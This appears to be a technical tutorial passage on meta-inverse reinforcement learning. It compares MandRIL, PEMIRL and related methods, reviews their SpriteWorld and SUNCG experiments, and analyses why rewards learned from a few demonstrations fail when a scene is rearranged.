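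φ_k = φ* + (1 − αh)ᵏ(θ − φ*)

The value after k steps is a weighted average of the starting value θ and the best-fitting value, with weight (1 − αh)ᵏ on the starting value. The most probable value under a Gaussian prior centred on θ is also a weighted average of these two values, so a prior of the right width gives exactly the same answer. With αh = 0.1 and h = 1, one step leaves 90% of the weight on the starting value, which corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 0.33. Three steps leave 73%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.61, and twenty steps leave 12%, which corresponds to 2.7.

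The correspondence is exact only for a quadratic loss. The maximum entropy loss is not quadratic, and in the four-state house it has no minimum. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian interpretation is a coarse approximation for deep networks, and that the adapted weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones under any such posterior.

The Gaussian reading is still useful for thinking about the number of steps. MandRIL was trained with one to three inner steps, but its performance on new tasks kept improving with up to 20. On this reading, the prior implied by one to three steps was too narrow for the new tasks. The outer loop had never tested the weights that the extra steps reached, so their good performance is an empirical finding about these tasks and does not follow from the training objective.

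MandRIL also differs from Bayesian inference in how it responds to the number of demonstrations, K. Bayesian inference gives ten demonstrations more weight against the prior than one. MandRIL's inner loss averages the visits over the demonstrations, so in the quadratic example the starting value has a weight of (1 − αh)ᵏ whether K is one or ten. More demonstrations make φ* more accurate, but they don't increase its weight unless the experimenter also allows more steps.

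### Networks that take the demonstration as an input

A large enough network could in principle learn its own adaptation rule, including one that imitates gradient descent. Xu and colleagues built two such networks to compare with MandRIL. Both add one input channel to MandRIL's convolutional network, but they fill that channel differently.

The *demonstration-conditioned* network receives a map of the squares that the expert visited, enlarged to the size of the image and added to it as an extra channel. The *recurrent* learner reads the expert's coordinates one step at a time with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory along a sequence, and predicts a grid to use as the extra channel. Xu and colleagues also tried starting the LSTM's memory from features of the image, but this brought no improvement. In both cases, meta-training fits the weights to all tasks together, and a new demonstration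 changes only the input.

Both networks fitted the adaptation environment well but did badly once the objects had moved, possibly because of their inputs. A map of visits records where the expert walked but not what stood there. If the network receives the map with an image of the original scene, it can infer that the trail ends at a particular building. If the image shows the evaluation environment instead, the trail may end at an empty spot, and the network cannot tell which object used to be there. MandRIL avoids this problem because it processes the demonstration and its scene together during adaptation and carries only the adapted weights over to the next scene.

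The comparison therefore tests these particular input formats at least as much as conditioning in general. Conditioning might do better if the network received both scenes, or if the code described the goal instead of the route.

### PEMIRL: a code for the task

PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), the method of Yu and colleagues, uses such a code. It has three networks:

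- an encoder q(m|τ), which reads a trajectory τ and gives a probability distribution over codes m, usually a few numbers long;
- a reward f(s, a, m), which scores an action in a state given the code;
- a policy π(a|s, m), which acts according to the code.

PEMIRL needs neither known dynamics nor labels grouping demonstrations by task. This makes data collection easier, since researchers can record many people doing related things without sorting the recordings.

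In place of the planning step, PEMIRL uses adversarial IRL. The part that tells expert from policy is called the discriminator, and its formula for the probability that a step came from an expert contains the reward:

D(s, a, m) = exp f(s, a, m) / (exp f(s, a, m) + π(a|s, m))

The policy learns from the signal log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. This is the inferred reward plus a bonus for actions the policy rarely takes, and maximising it produces the maximum entropy behaviour for f. Suppose f = 0 for an action the policy takes half the time. Then D = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, so the discriminator rates the action as more likely to be the expert's, and the policy learns to take it more often. If the policy comes to take the action every time, D falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance. The two networks are trained in alternation, so f rises for behaviour the experts show and the policy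 moves towards that behaviour.

Nothing so far forces f to use the code. A reward that ignores m and describes the average of all tasks is a possible outcome, much like the single best reward for a mixture of tile-lovers and carpet-lovers. Yu and colleagues prevent this by maximising the *mutual information* between codes and trajectories, a measure of how much a trajectory reveals about the code that produced it. They cannot compute it directly, so they add a term that they can estimate:

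L_info = E[log q(m|τ)], averaged over codes m and trajectories τ that the policy produces with code m

The encoder has to recover the code from the policy's behaviour. If two errands are equally common and the reward ignores the code, the policy behaves the same way for both. The encoder can do no better than a probability of one half, so L_info is at most log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If each code leads to a recognisable route, L_info can reach 0. The gradient of L_info raises f along trajectories from which the encoder recovers the code better than average, and lowers it along the others. Yu and colleagues prove that their estimate of this gradient is unbiased only when the policy is optimal for the current reward, which is never quite true during training.

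They also split the reward into a part r(s, m) that depends only on the state and the code, and a shaping part γh(s′, m) − h(s, m) of the kind described in the previous section. During training, the shaping part can absorb hints that depend on the dynamics, so that r can stay closer to the goal. For a new task, the encoder turns one demonstration into a code, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the reward with that code.

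MandRIL scores an adapted reward on demonstrations that the inner step did not use, whereas PEMIRL's published algorithm scores an expert demonstration using a code inferred from that same demonstration. Without task labels, PEMIRL cannot find another demonstration of the same task to use as a test. The encoder can therefore overfit by putting incidental details into the code, such as the side on which the expert passed an obstacle, if they help the discriminator recognise that trajectory. L_info does not discourage this, since a detail that shows up in the policy's behaviour is easy to recover.

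### What PEMIRL's experiments measured

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control problems, giving it one demonstration of each test task. A point mass had to reach a goal behind a barrier, a four-legged ant had to walk forwards or backwards, one robot arm had to sweep an object to a target, and another had to push a mug to a target. Three of the problems had 100 meta-training tasks and 30 test tasks, which differed in the position of the goal. The ant had only two tasks, so its results can hardly measure how well the method infers an unseen task.

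In the first set of tests, the dynamics stayed the same and the policy from meta-training acted on the new code. In the maze, PEMIRL averaged a return of −7.37, compared with −5.21 for the expert, −51.39 for random actions and −18.15 for adversarial IRL without a code. But two imitation methods with an encoder and no usable reward did about as well as PEMIRL, scoring −6.68 and −7.66. Results were similar for the mug. PEMIRL had a modest lead in sweeping (−74 against −87 for the better imitation method), and one of the imitation methods was slightly ahead on the ant. These scores show that a code from one demonstration can convey the position of a new goal, but they provide little evidence about the reward, since the policy could have learned to follow codes without it.

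The second set put the reward to use. After the demonstration, Yu and colleagues moved the barrier to the other side of the maze or shortened and disabled the ant's two front legs. They then either ran the existing policy or trained a new one on the inferred reward:

| Average return over five runs | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Best imitation policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
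| PEMIRL's existing policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy, reward from adversarial IRL without a code | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy, PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

Training on the inferred reward closed about 84% of the gap between PEMIRL's existing policy and the expert in the maze, and about 53% for the ant. Videos from Yu and colleagues show the existing imitation policy stuck at the moved wall, while the policy trained on the inferred reward goes around it. This is good evidence that the inferred reward described the goal and not just the route.

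It is weaker evidence about rearranged scenes. The goal in the maze stayed at the same coordinates when the barrier moved, so a reward for being near those coordinates was enough. In SpriteWorld the goal object moved, so the reward had to depend on the object's appearance. A method could therefore pass the maze test and fail the SpriteWorld test. The paper contains no direct comparison with MandRIL, which could not run in these continuous worlds.

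The new policies also needed a lot of practice, because one demonstration is enough to specify the task but the robot still has to learn how to do it. In the altered maze, training took 5.4 million simulation steps on PEMIRL's reward and 4 million on the true reward. For the disabled ant, it took 18 million and 15 million.

Removing L_info lowered the return in the altered maze from −14.13 to −39.24, well below even the imitation policies. The complete method scored −9.04 in the main comparison, higher than the −14.13 here, so the ablation figures are best compared only with one another. The ablations also varied the length of the code. PEMIRL scored −10.58 with one number, −14.13 with three, which Yu and colleagues give as the correct number of dimensions, and −15.41 with five. Yu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to choosing the wrong length, since every version beat the baselines.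 The return also fell as the code got longer, as one would expect if a longer code let in more incidental detail, although results from a single maze cannot establish that.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, in *SMILe*, likewise build meta-IRL on policies that depend on a context.

### Driving styles and crowds

Adversarial IRL also works with gradient-based adaptation. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, combined it with Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Reptile takes several ordinary gradient steps on each task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the average of the adapted ones:

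θ ← θ + β × average over tasks of (θᵢ − θ)

This avoids the second derivatives in MandRIL's meta-gradient. The method also skips step 4, so it doesn't check the adapted reward on a separate set of demonstrations. It learns starting weights for both the discriminator and the policy, and updates the discriminator 50 times for each policy update because the policy needs a useful reward signal early on.

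Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lane change, in which the car must choose a gap in traffic and when to move. They treated each driving style as a task. They trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of a conservative and a neutral style, then gave the method between 5 and 50 demonstrations of an aggressive one. It performed well with about 10, ahead of adversarial IRL trained from scratch and a model pretrained on both styles together and then fine-tuned. Its driving also resembled the expert's more closely. For maximum speed, the distance between its distribution and the expert's was 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the fine-tuned model and 0.27 for the one trained from scratch.

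Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on one held-out task, so their experiment provides only one observation about new tasks. They measured how the adapted policy drove but did not train a fresh policy on the adapted reward. They calculated the total returns from the discriminator's output, not from a known true reward. The experiment therefore supports faster imitation of a new driving style but does not show whether the reward would work on a different road.

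*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL to large populations. In a mean field game, each agent responds to the distribution of all agents' states, called the mean field, instead of to every other agent separately. A taxi driver, for example, cares how many empty taxis are in each district. The reward becomes r(s, a, μ, m), where μ is the mean field and m is again the task, here a type of preference.

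Because the demonstrations come from a mixture of types, the method also has to estimate a separate mean field for each type, weighting each trajectory by the probability that the encoder assigns to that type. An encoder error therefore affects the reward through both the code and the mean field estimate.

In simulations of virus infection, malware and investment in product quality, Chen and colleagues' method produced policies closer to the expert's than those from two earlier methods that had no code. The scores average over the same distribution of types that produced the demonstrations, so they do not measure a new-task gap. The researchers also applied the method to a month of New York taxi records from part of Queens, with two types of driver. In one setting, the resulting pricing raised average driver profit by 2.8%, or 13 cents a ride, while the number of passengers fell by 0.4%.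 These profits come from a model of drivers' preferences that the method helped to fit, and no driver worked under the new prices.

### Where each kind of method can overfit

In gradient-based methods, the starting weights θ and the number of gradient steps determine how closely the reward fits the demonstrated scene. If every dock in the meta-training houses stood against a blue wall, a reward adapted from θ might learn to respond to blue more quickly than to docks, and after a few steps it would attribute a new demonstration to the wall's colour. Too few steps lead to underfitting because the reward remains close to θ. More steps reduce the loss on the given demonstrations using any available features, of which a network with hundreds of thousands of weights has many. The loss in the adaptation environment can be low even when the starting weights favour the wrong feature or too many steps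 have overfitted the reward.

Conditioning methods fix the set of possible rewards during meta-training, and a demonstration can only select from that set. PEMIRL encodes each demonstration in three numbers, which leaves little room to memorise a route. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar demonstration the wrong code, perhaps by mapping a new goal to the nearest familiar one, the reward is already wrong in the adaptation environment, where the error is easier to notice. PEMIRL takes no gradient steps on the reward at test time that could correct the error, whereas MandRIL can keep fitting its reward.

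The size of the extra input matters as much as the choice to condition on it. The visit map in the comparison by Xu and colleagues covers 400 squares, enough to record the expert's whole route. A network given this map can lower its training loss by assigning high rewards to the squares the expert visited. That works in the demonstrated scene, but in the next scene it sends the robot to the old coordinates.

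## Which experiment showed the overfitting, and what were its numbers?

The visit map failed in SpriteWorld, the grid world where Xu and colleagues compared MandRIL with other methods. Their results, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, are the source of the finding that a meta-learned reward can fit a few demonstrations well and then fail on a new arrangement of the same objects. The failures were mostly in the other methods, and MandRIL lost little performance.

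### The tasks in SpriteWorld

SpriteWorld's sprites are pictures from the strategy game StarCraft. Each scene is an 80×80-pixel image of randomly generated terrain with three sprites, which can be buildings or characters. One sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The underlying grid is 20×20, which gives 400 states. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares and has at most 15 steps. The penalty for each step is 8 onto an obstacle, 2 onto grass and 1 onto dirt.

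If we ignore discounting, a direct path over six squares of grass has a total penalty of 12, so a detour over ten squares of dirt is better. If an obstacle occupies one square of a six-square dirt path, the total penalty is 13, so the agent should prefer any clear dirt path of up to twelve squares.

The reward network has to infer rewards from pixels, without labels for the objects they show. If a demonstration curves around a tank, stays mostly on dirt and ends at a factory, the network has to infer that the factory is the goal, that tanks should be avoided, and that dirt is better than grass. A demonstration has at most 15 steps, so it passes through no more than about 4% of the squares, and the network has to estimate the reward of the rest from their appearance.

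The 100 sprites can form 161,700 trios, and any sprite in a trio can be the goal, so there are 485,100 possible tasks. Meta-training used 1,000 of them, about 0.2%. A typical sprite was therefore the goal in about ten tasks and an obstacle in about twenty. Almost every trio in the held-out tasks was new, but each of its sprites had appeared in meta-training many times in both roles.

The test set contained 32 held-out tasks. Xu and colleagues kept the sprites in these tasks away from the edges of the image, because an agent could otherwise reach some goals without having to avoid anything. In meta-training, the sprites could be anywhere, so the held-out tasks were somewhat harder as well as new. This difference should not affect the comparison between the two scenes of a held-out task, since both follow the same placement rule.

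A further test used five sprites that were absent from meta-training. Five sprites make only ten trios, or 30 tasks if any sprite in a trio can be the goal, and each sprite appears in six trios. If one of the five happened to resemble one from meta-training, it could influence most of the results. This test is therefore closer to a sample of five new objects than to one of 32 independent tasks.

### What "training performance" means here

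Xu and colleagues call a method's score in the adaptation environment of a held-out task its "training performance", and its score in the evaluation environment its "test performance". The difference between the two shows how much the score changes in a new environment. "Training" here does not mean meta-training, so the curves do not show a failure to transfer to new tasks.

The score was the expected value difference (EVD). SpriteWorld's grid is small enough for exact planning, so a poor score there points to a fault in the reward rather than in policy training.

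Xu and colleagues compared MandRIL with the demonstration-conditioned network, the recurrent learner and maximum entropy IRL trained from scratch. They expected the from-scratch method to overfit, especially with few demonstrations.

### The results with rearranged objects

Xu and colleagues plotted the EVD against the number of demonstrations and described the main results in words:

| Method | Adaptation environment | Same sprites in new positions | Unseen sprites in new positions |
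|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | Good fit | About the same EVD, even with fewer than ten demonstrations | Slightly higher EVD |
| IRL from scratch | Good fit | Much higher EVD with few demonstrations; level with MandRIL from 20 on | Higher EVD than MandRIL with few demonstrations |
| Demonstration-conditioned network | Good fit | Much higher EVD, especially below ten demonstrations | Much higher EVD, especially below ten demonstrations |
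| Recurrent learner | Good fit | EVD above 60 | EVD above 60 |

All four methods could fit the adaptation environment as the number of demonstrations grew, so underfitting cannot be the main explanation for the poor results elsewhere. The competing methods found rewards that worked in the scene with the demonstrations, but they overfitted considerably until they had at least ten demonstrations.

The recurrent learner's EVD of more than 60 is very large for this grid, where walking on grass instead of dirt for all 15 steps lowers the total reward by only 15. The learner must therefore be making more serious errors, such as missing the goal or repeatedly walking through obstacles. Xu and colleagues tried two sizes for the network's memory and two for its input encoding, and neither choice affected performance. A poor choice of size is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but they did not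 try a different way of presenting the demonstration and its scene together.

With few demonstrations, MandRIL did best, followed by IRL from scratch, which uses no meta-training. The two networks that had trained on 1,000 earlier tasks did worse than IRL from scratch, so they showed negative transfer. The SpriteWorld results therefore show that meta-learning can reduce or increase the new-environment gap, depending on how the method stores and uses what it has learned.

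By 20 demonstrations, IRL from scratch had caught up with MandRIL on familiar sprites, so the benefit of meta-learning was that it needed fewer demonstrations for each new task. But meta-training requires demonstrations too. If people had to supply them, each meta-training task would need at least two, one for the inner loop and one for the outer loop, for a total of at least 2,000. Even if MandRIL saved 20 demonstrations on every new task, it would take 100 new tasks to offset that total, and the true saving is smaller because MandRIL still needs some demonstrations for each task. A household robot with many owners might reach that number of tasks quickly, but a laboratory with a handful of tasks would do better to collect more demonstrations of each.

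MandRIL's result on unseen sprites is encouraging because it still outperformed every other method, which a network that had memorised the 100 familiar sprites could not have done. However, the five new sprites came from the same game and had the same drawing style, so the result does not show that the method would work on photographs or a different kind of terrain.

### Errands in simulated houses

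The other experiment used SUNCG, a collection of simulated houses. In NAV tasks, the robot must go to a particular place. In PICK tasks, it must fetch an object and carry it somewhere else, which is harder because it has to complete two stages in the right order.

Xu and colleagues used 1,004 errands for meta-training, 236 held-out errands in the same houses, and another 173 in houses the methods had never seen. They gave each method five demonstrations of a held-out errand and averaged the success rates over three training runs.

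Xu and colleagues added a random walk to each episode, which prevents the robot from succeeding just by repeating the expert's route. In the earlier version of these errands, the robot always started from the same place as the expert. If the expert reached the kitchen by taking four steps forward, turning left and taking two more steps, a robot could get a perfect score by replaying those moves without looking at the house. It could also get a perfect score by following a reward that assigned high values to the squares along that route. In both cases, the robot would succeed without having learned where the kitchen is.

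After a random walk, the robot may start two steps to the side and facing a wall, so replaying the recorded moves would fail. A reward that correctly identifies the kitchen still works, because the robot can plan a route from wherever it is. But the random walk varies only the starting point, not the arrangement of the house.

The results for the 236 errands in familiar houses were:

| Success rate (%) | PICK | NAV | Published total | Total recalculated from the two columns |
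|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| IRL after average-gradient pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 71.9 |

Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, almost always failed. Five demonstrations only cover what to do on and near five routes, and the random walk often puts the robot somewhere else. IRL from scratch, which infers a reward and plans with it, completed most of the NAV errands with the same number of demonstrations. Even without meta-learning, it clearly worked better on these errands than copying actions.

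### An error in the totals

MandRIL's published total of 77.3% is too high given its PICK and NAV scores. The total should be an average of the two scores, weighted by the number of errands of each type. The other four rows all imply that PICK made up about 49% of the errands. With that weight, MandRIL's total is 0.49 × 52.3 + 0.51 × 90.7, or about 72%.

MandRIL led IRL from scratch by 9.9 percentage points on PICK and 2.8 points on NAV, so its average lead cannot be the 11.9 points that the published totals give, whatever the weights. The recalculated totals reduce the lead to about 6 points.

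The same problem affects the unseen houses, where the other rows imply a PICK share of about 32%. At that share, MandRIL's separate scores give a total of about 80%, but its published total is 82.6%. The totals for DAgger, an imitation method that asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, don't match its separate scores either. The cause may be a simple mistake in preparing the tables. MandRIL has the best PICK and NAV scores with or without the error, so those are the scores to use.

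### What adaptation and pre-training contributed

Before adaptation, MandRIL completed 35.3% of NAV errands and 6.0% of PICK errands. With five demonstrations, it completed 90.7% and 52.3%, so most of its success came from information about the particular errand. Because the initial reward was good enough for about a third of NAV errands, a success on NAV is weaker evidence that the method learned from the demonstrations than a success on PICK.

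Xu and colleagues used average-gradient pre-training to test whether any exposure to earlier errands would have been enough. They trained one reward network by following the average gradient across all the meta-training errands, then fitted it to the five demonstrations of each new errand. Unlike MandRIL's outer loop, this pre-training does not score the reward after adaptation.

The pre-trained network did worse than a network with random weights, by 5.1 points on PICK and 4.2 points on NAV. This is the paper's clearest case of negative transfer, because both networks adapted by the same kind of gradient descent and differed mainly in their starting weights. It shows that MandRIL's advantage came partly from its meta-training objective, not from related data alone.

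It is hard to judge how certain these differences are. There were about 116 PICK errands in the familiar houses. Treating each method's results as a separate random sample of that size gives a 95% interval of about ±13 points for a difference in PICK success, which is larger than either MandRIL's 9.9-point lead or the 5.1-point negative transfer. For NAV, the intervals are about ±8 and ±9 points, also larger than the measured differences. These intervals are probably too wide, because the methods attempted the same errands and the results average three runs. Comparing the methods errand by errand would give a better answer, but this can't be done from the published averages.

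In the unseen houses, MandRIL completed roughly 56% of PICK errands, compared with 48% for IRL from scratch. On NAV errands, the rates were about 91% and 90%. MandRIL's lead was about two points smaller on each type of errand than in the familiar houses. With only about 55 PICK errands in the unseen houses, a change that small could easily be chance. There is no sign that MandRIL's advantage collapses in a new house, but a moderate decline is still possible.

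### How far the two experiments go

SpriteWorld directly measures the overfitting that occurs when objects move, but SUNCG does not. Xu and colleagues do not describe a rearranged version of each SUNCG house. The "unseen houses" in SUNCG were absent from meta-training, but the robot still receives five demonstrations in each house before the test. A reward that depended on the sofa's position could therefore succeed there if the sofa stayed in place.

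This also leaves the failures on PICK unexplained. MandRIL failed on nearly half of these errands in houses where it had just received demonstrations. The reward might have overfitted the demonstrated routes and failed from other starting points, or it might have underfitted, perhaps because five demonstrations and a few gradient steps were not enough to learn a two-stage errand. Testing each reward from the demonstrations' starting points would help separate these explanations, since only an overfitted reward should do well there.

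Both experiments used simulated experts. In SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues computed the expert's behaviour from the true costs, and their method assumes an expert who follows the maximum entropy model. A person might hesitate, take a habitual route, or avoid a tank for reasons unrelated to the task. MandRIL could then need more than a handful of demonstrations, and IRL from scratch might need more than 20 to catch up. The thresholds of ten and 20 demonstrations are specific to this grid and these experts, not general rules.

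Xu and colleagues stored the expert's optimal policy for every SpriteWorld meta-training task, so information was scarce only in the held-out tasks, even though that scarcity is what motivates MandRIL. A real collection of 1,000 earlier tasks would probably contain a few imperfect recordings of each, and the SpriteWorld experiment does not show how much of MandRIL's advantage would remain with such data.

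Xu and colleagues knew of no earlier method for meta-learning rewards in this setting, so they adapted two methods from other areas of meta-learning for comparison. They tried only two values for each learning rate and for the penalty on large weights. Specialists in conditioning methods might have built stronger versions. This is less of a concern for the comparison with IRL from scratch, because that method is standard and uses the same kind of reward network.

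All of these results come from one laboratory. Later meta-IRL methods were tested on other problems, such as continuous mazes and large populations of agents, so those tests can't confirm or refute the SpriteWorld curves. A replication would not need robots or human volunteers, because the grid is small, the cost functions are simple, and a computer can generate the demonstrations. With several hundred held-out tasks and several layouts for each, it could measure the new-environment gap at every number of demonstrations and how much that gap varies from task to task.

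## Why can a reward fit a few demonstrations and fail when the scene changes?

In SpriteWorld, IRL from scratch found rewards that worked in the demonstrated scene but failed after the sprites moved. This method doesn't use earlier tasks, so the failure must come from the single task itself. Many rewards explain a few demonstrations from one scene equally well, and some of them depend on features that only happened to appear with the goal. Such a reward agrees with the true one in the demonstrated scene but can disagree with it when the scene changes.

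### Accidental features

Suppose an expert walks to a red toolbox that stands beside a plant. "Reach the toolbox" explains the demonstration, but so do "reach that spot on the floor", "reach the plant" and "follow those squares". A second demonstration may expose some of the wrong rewards and leave others standing:

| Second demonstration | "Reach that spot" | "Reach the plant" | "Follow those squares" |
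|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, new starting point | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Toolbox and plant moved together | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| Only the plant moved | Fits | Fails | Fits |

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may infer "avoid laptops" when the person meant that liquids should stay away from electronics. The paper distinguishes this from a second fault, in which the reward is right for the objects in the demonstrations but gives arbitrary values to unfamiliar ones. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush may score modelling clay almost at random, even though both are art supplies. Rearranging familiar objects mostly tests for the first fault, whereas new objects can reveal both.

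### A red object in a corridor

A robot starts in the middle of a corridor seven squares long and walks to either end, where the trip finishes. Reaching a red object gives a reward of 10, and each step subtracts 1. The object is at the right end, so the expert walks right and earns 10 − 3 = 7.

The rewards "go to red" and "go right" agree on every square in this layout. Under the maximum entropy model, both therefore give the expert's route a probability of exp(7) / (exp(7) + exp(−3)), or 0.99995. Each further demonstration in the same layout multiplies both likelihoods by the same number, so the two rewards fit equally well however many demonstrations the expert gives.

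If the object moves to the left end, an agent that follows "go right" earns −3 when it could have earned 7. The expected value difference is therefore 0 in the old layout and 10 in the new one. If the object is equally likely to be at either end on future trips, an agent following the wrong reward earns an average of 5 less per trip than it could have.

One demonstration with the object on the left is enough to tell the two rewards apart. The expert's new route has a probability of 0.99995 under "go to red" and 0.00005 under "go right", a ratio of about 22,000 to one.

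If each new layout places the object at random, "go right" survives n layouts with probability (1/2)^(n−1). The exponent is n − 1 because the first layout suggested the wrong reward and so cannot contradict it. The last column of the table assumes that the method uses "go right" whenever it has survived:

| Demonstrations | Layouts | Probability that "go right" survives | Average true reward lost per future trip |
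|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/512 | 0.01 |

The variety of scenes can matter more than the number of demonstrations. Two demonstrations in different layouts are more useful here than ten in the same layout.

A neural network can respond to far more features than left and right. Suppose 1,000 accidental features fit the first demonstration, and each has an independent one-half chance of fitting each new layout. Counting the first layout, about 62 will still fit after five layouts and about one after eleven. With twice as many features, it takes only one more layout to reduce them to the same number.

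Objects in real rooms are less evenly split between left and right than coin tosses are between heads and tails, so a wrong rule is harder to rule out. If the object is on the right in nine layouts out of ten and the first layout suggests "go right", that rule has a 39% chance of fitting the next nine as well. It will then work on most trips and lose 10 on the rest.

### Measurements of variety and number

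In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the range of scenes while keeping the number of demonstrations at five. In their method, FLORA, a language model writes a short program that estimates progress from the movements of tracked objects, and a numerical search tunes the program's constants. FLORA is neither IRL nor meta-learning.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull a lever. The five demonstrations covered the full range of positions in the task, half of it or an eighth of it. The researchers then used the learned reward to rank successful, partly successful and random attempts, and compared the ranking with that of the simulator's own reward. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match:

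| Range covered by the five demonstrations | Original task | Object and gripper shifted by 40 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| One eighth | 0.89 | 0.17 |

The scores on the original task don't reveal the failure. Collecting five new demonstrations with other random seeds changed the shifted score by at most 0.02, so an unlucky draw probably doesn't explain the fall to 0.17. The reward had mainly lost the ability to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Even with the narrowest coverage, it still tended to rise during successful attempts after the shift, with a correlation of 0.80 between reward and time.

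Changing the number of demonstrations had a smaller effect. Across eight tasks, the average ranking score after the shift was 0.42 with three demonstrations, 0.57 with five and 0.58 with ten. This comparison between number and variety is imperfect, because the coverage test used only the lever task and the extra demonstrations probably added some new positions too.

The coverage result also has two possible explanations. A wider range of positions may have broken an accidental link between position and success, or it may have included positions closer to those in the test. Another comparison supports the first explanation. FLORA normally measures positions relative to the objects in the task. Without this step, the average ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.78 in the original scenes and from 0.57 to 0.47 in the shifted ones, as one would expect if the reward had started to rely on absolute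 position.

Noisy demonstrations, as well as narrow coverage, may cause a reward to work on the original task but fail when the scene changes. When the researchers added noise to the actions in all five lever demonstrations, the score was 0.75 on the original task and 0.13 after the shift.

The demonstrations also contained no failures, which left the reward for failed attempts largely unconstrained. The researchers replaced FLORA's program with a transformer, a type of neural network, and trained it on the same data. In the original scenes, the transformer tracked progress through successful attempts slightly better than the program (0.99 against 0.97), but its ranking score was lower (0.60 against 0.80). A reward can therefore fit the demonstrations almost perfectly and still recognise failure poorly, even before the scene changes.

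*TW-CRL* (2025) gives less direct evidence from a maze with traps. The demonstrations had the goal in a single cell, and the tests placed it in that cell, in one of three cells or anywhere. The average return of GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, fell from 159 with one cell to 60 with three and 55 with any cell. The paper's own method fell only from 253 to 221. The paper reports a drop for every method, but its table shows that a competing method, MERIT, rose from 51 to 68, with wide variation between runs. A goal that can be anywhere may be harder to reach, and the comparison includes no policy trained on the true reward to measure that effect. The drops therefore cannot all count as evidence that the methods had learned the goal's location.

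### Why more demonstrations in one scene can still help

In the corridor, extra demonstrations in the same layout don't help. But in SpriteWorld, IRL from scratch caught up with MandRIL on rearranged scenes once it had about 20 demonstrations from a single scene. The explanation here is inferred from how the test works, not measured.

The corridor has one starting point and no obstacles. A SpriteWorld demonstration crosses only a small part of the grid, so it may never come near one of the obstacles, and it then provides little evidence that the reward should penalise that obstacle. If the next demonstration starts elsewhere, the expert may have to go round the obstacle or choose between grass and dirt. An expert who starts to the right of the goal also has to walk left, which rules out a reward for simply going right.

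Demonstrations from new starting points cannot rule out the reward "go to that square", because they all still end there. Using a convolutional network probably helps, since it cannot easily reward a square for its coordinates, except perhaps near the edges. It has to rely mostly on what the square and its surroundings look like, and the goal keeps its appearance when it moves.

In one SpriteWorld scene, grass and dirt appear in many places and next to many different things, so the scene provides many tests of a preference for dirt. But it contains only one goal, in one place and with one set of neighbours. More demonstrations in that scene should therefore correct the rewards for terrain and obstacles more reliably than they distinguish the goal's reward from the reward for whatever is next to it.

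Only the number of demonstrations varies in the SpriteWorld curves, so they cannot confirm this account. An experiment could test it by holding that number fixed and varying the starting points and the layouts separately.

### What unlimited demonstrations can identify

Several theorems describe what IRL could learn if the expert's behaviour were known perfectly. They show which ambiguities come from too little data and which would remain with any amount of data.

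*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises every reward for which a known policy is optimal. In this analysis, the expert takes one fixed action in each state, and the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes the condition as

Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

where the sums run over next states s′, P gives the transition probabilities, and V is the expected return from following the expert's policy π. The expert's action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. All the probabilities come from the old environment, so the condition guarantees nothing once the dynamics change. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recount, Ng and Russell then choose the reward that best separates the expert's policy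 from the alternatives. That rule cannot break the tie in the corridor, where the two rewards are identical on every square.

Cao and colleagues study an expert who follows a maximum entropy policy, and they allow the reward to depend on the action as well as the state. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one, so n degrees of freedom remain. On a grid the size of SpriteWorld's, with eight moves from each of 400 squares, the policy would fix 2,800 of the 3,200 degrees of freedom and leave 400 open.

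Their first theorem implies that any two rewards f and f′ behind the same policy are related by

f′(s, a) = f(s, a) + w(s) − γ × (average of w(s′) over the next states)

where w can be any function of the state. This resembles potential shaping, but potential shaping depends on the state that the agent actually reaches, whereas f′ contains an average calculated with the *old* dynamics.

For example, suppose a robot is in a hall with two doors. The right door leads to the study and the left door to the kitchen, and the trip ends one step after the robot enters either room. The true reward is −1 for pushing the heavy left door and 0 otherwise, so the best choice is to go right. Let w be 10 for the study and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Under f′, going right gives −9 immediately and then 10 in the study, which is discounted to 9. The total is 0, the same as under the true reward.

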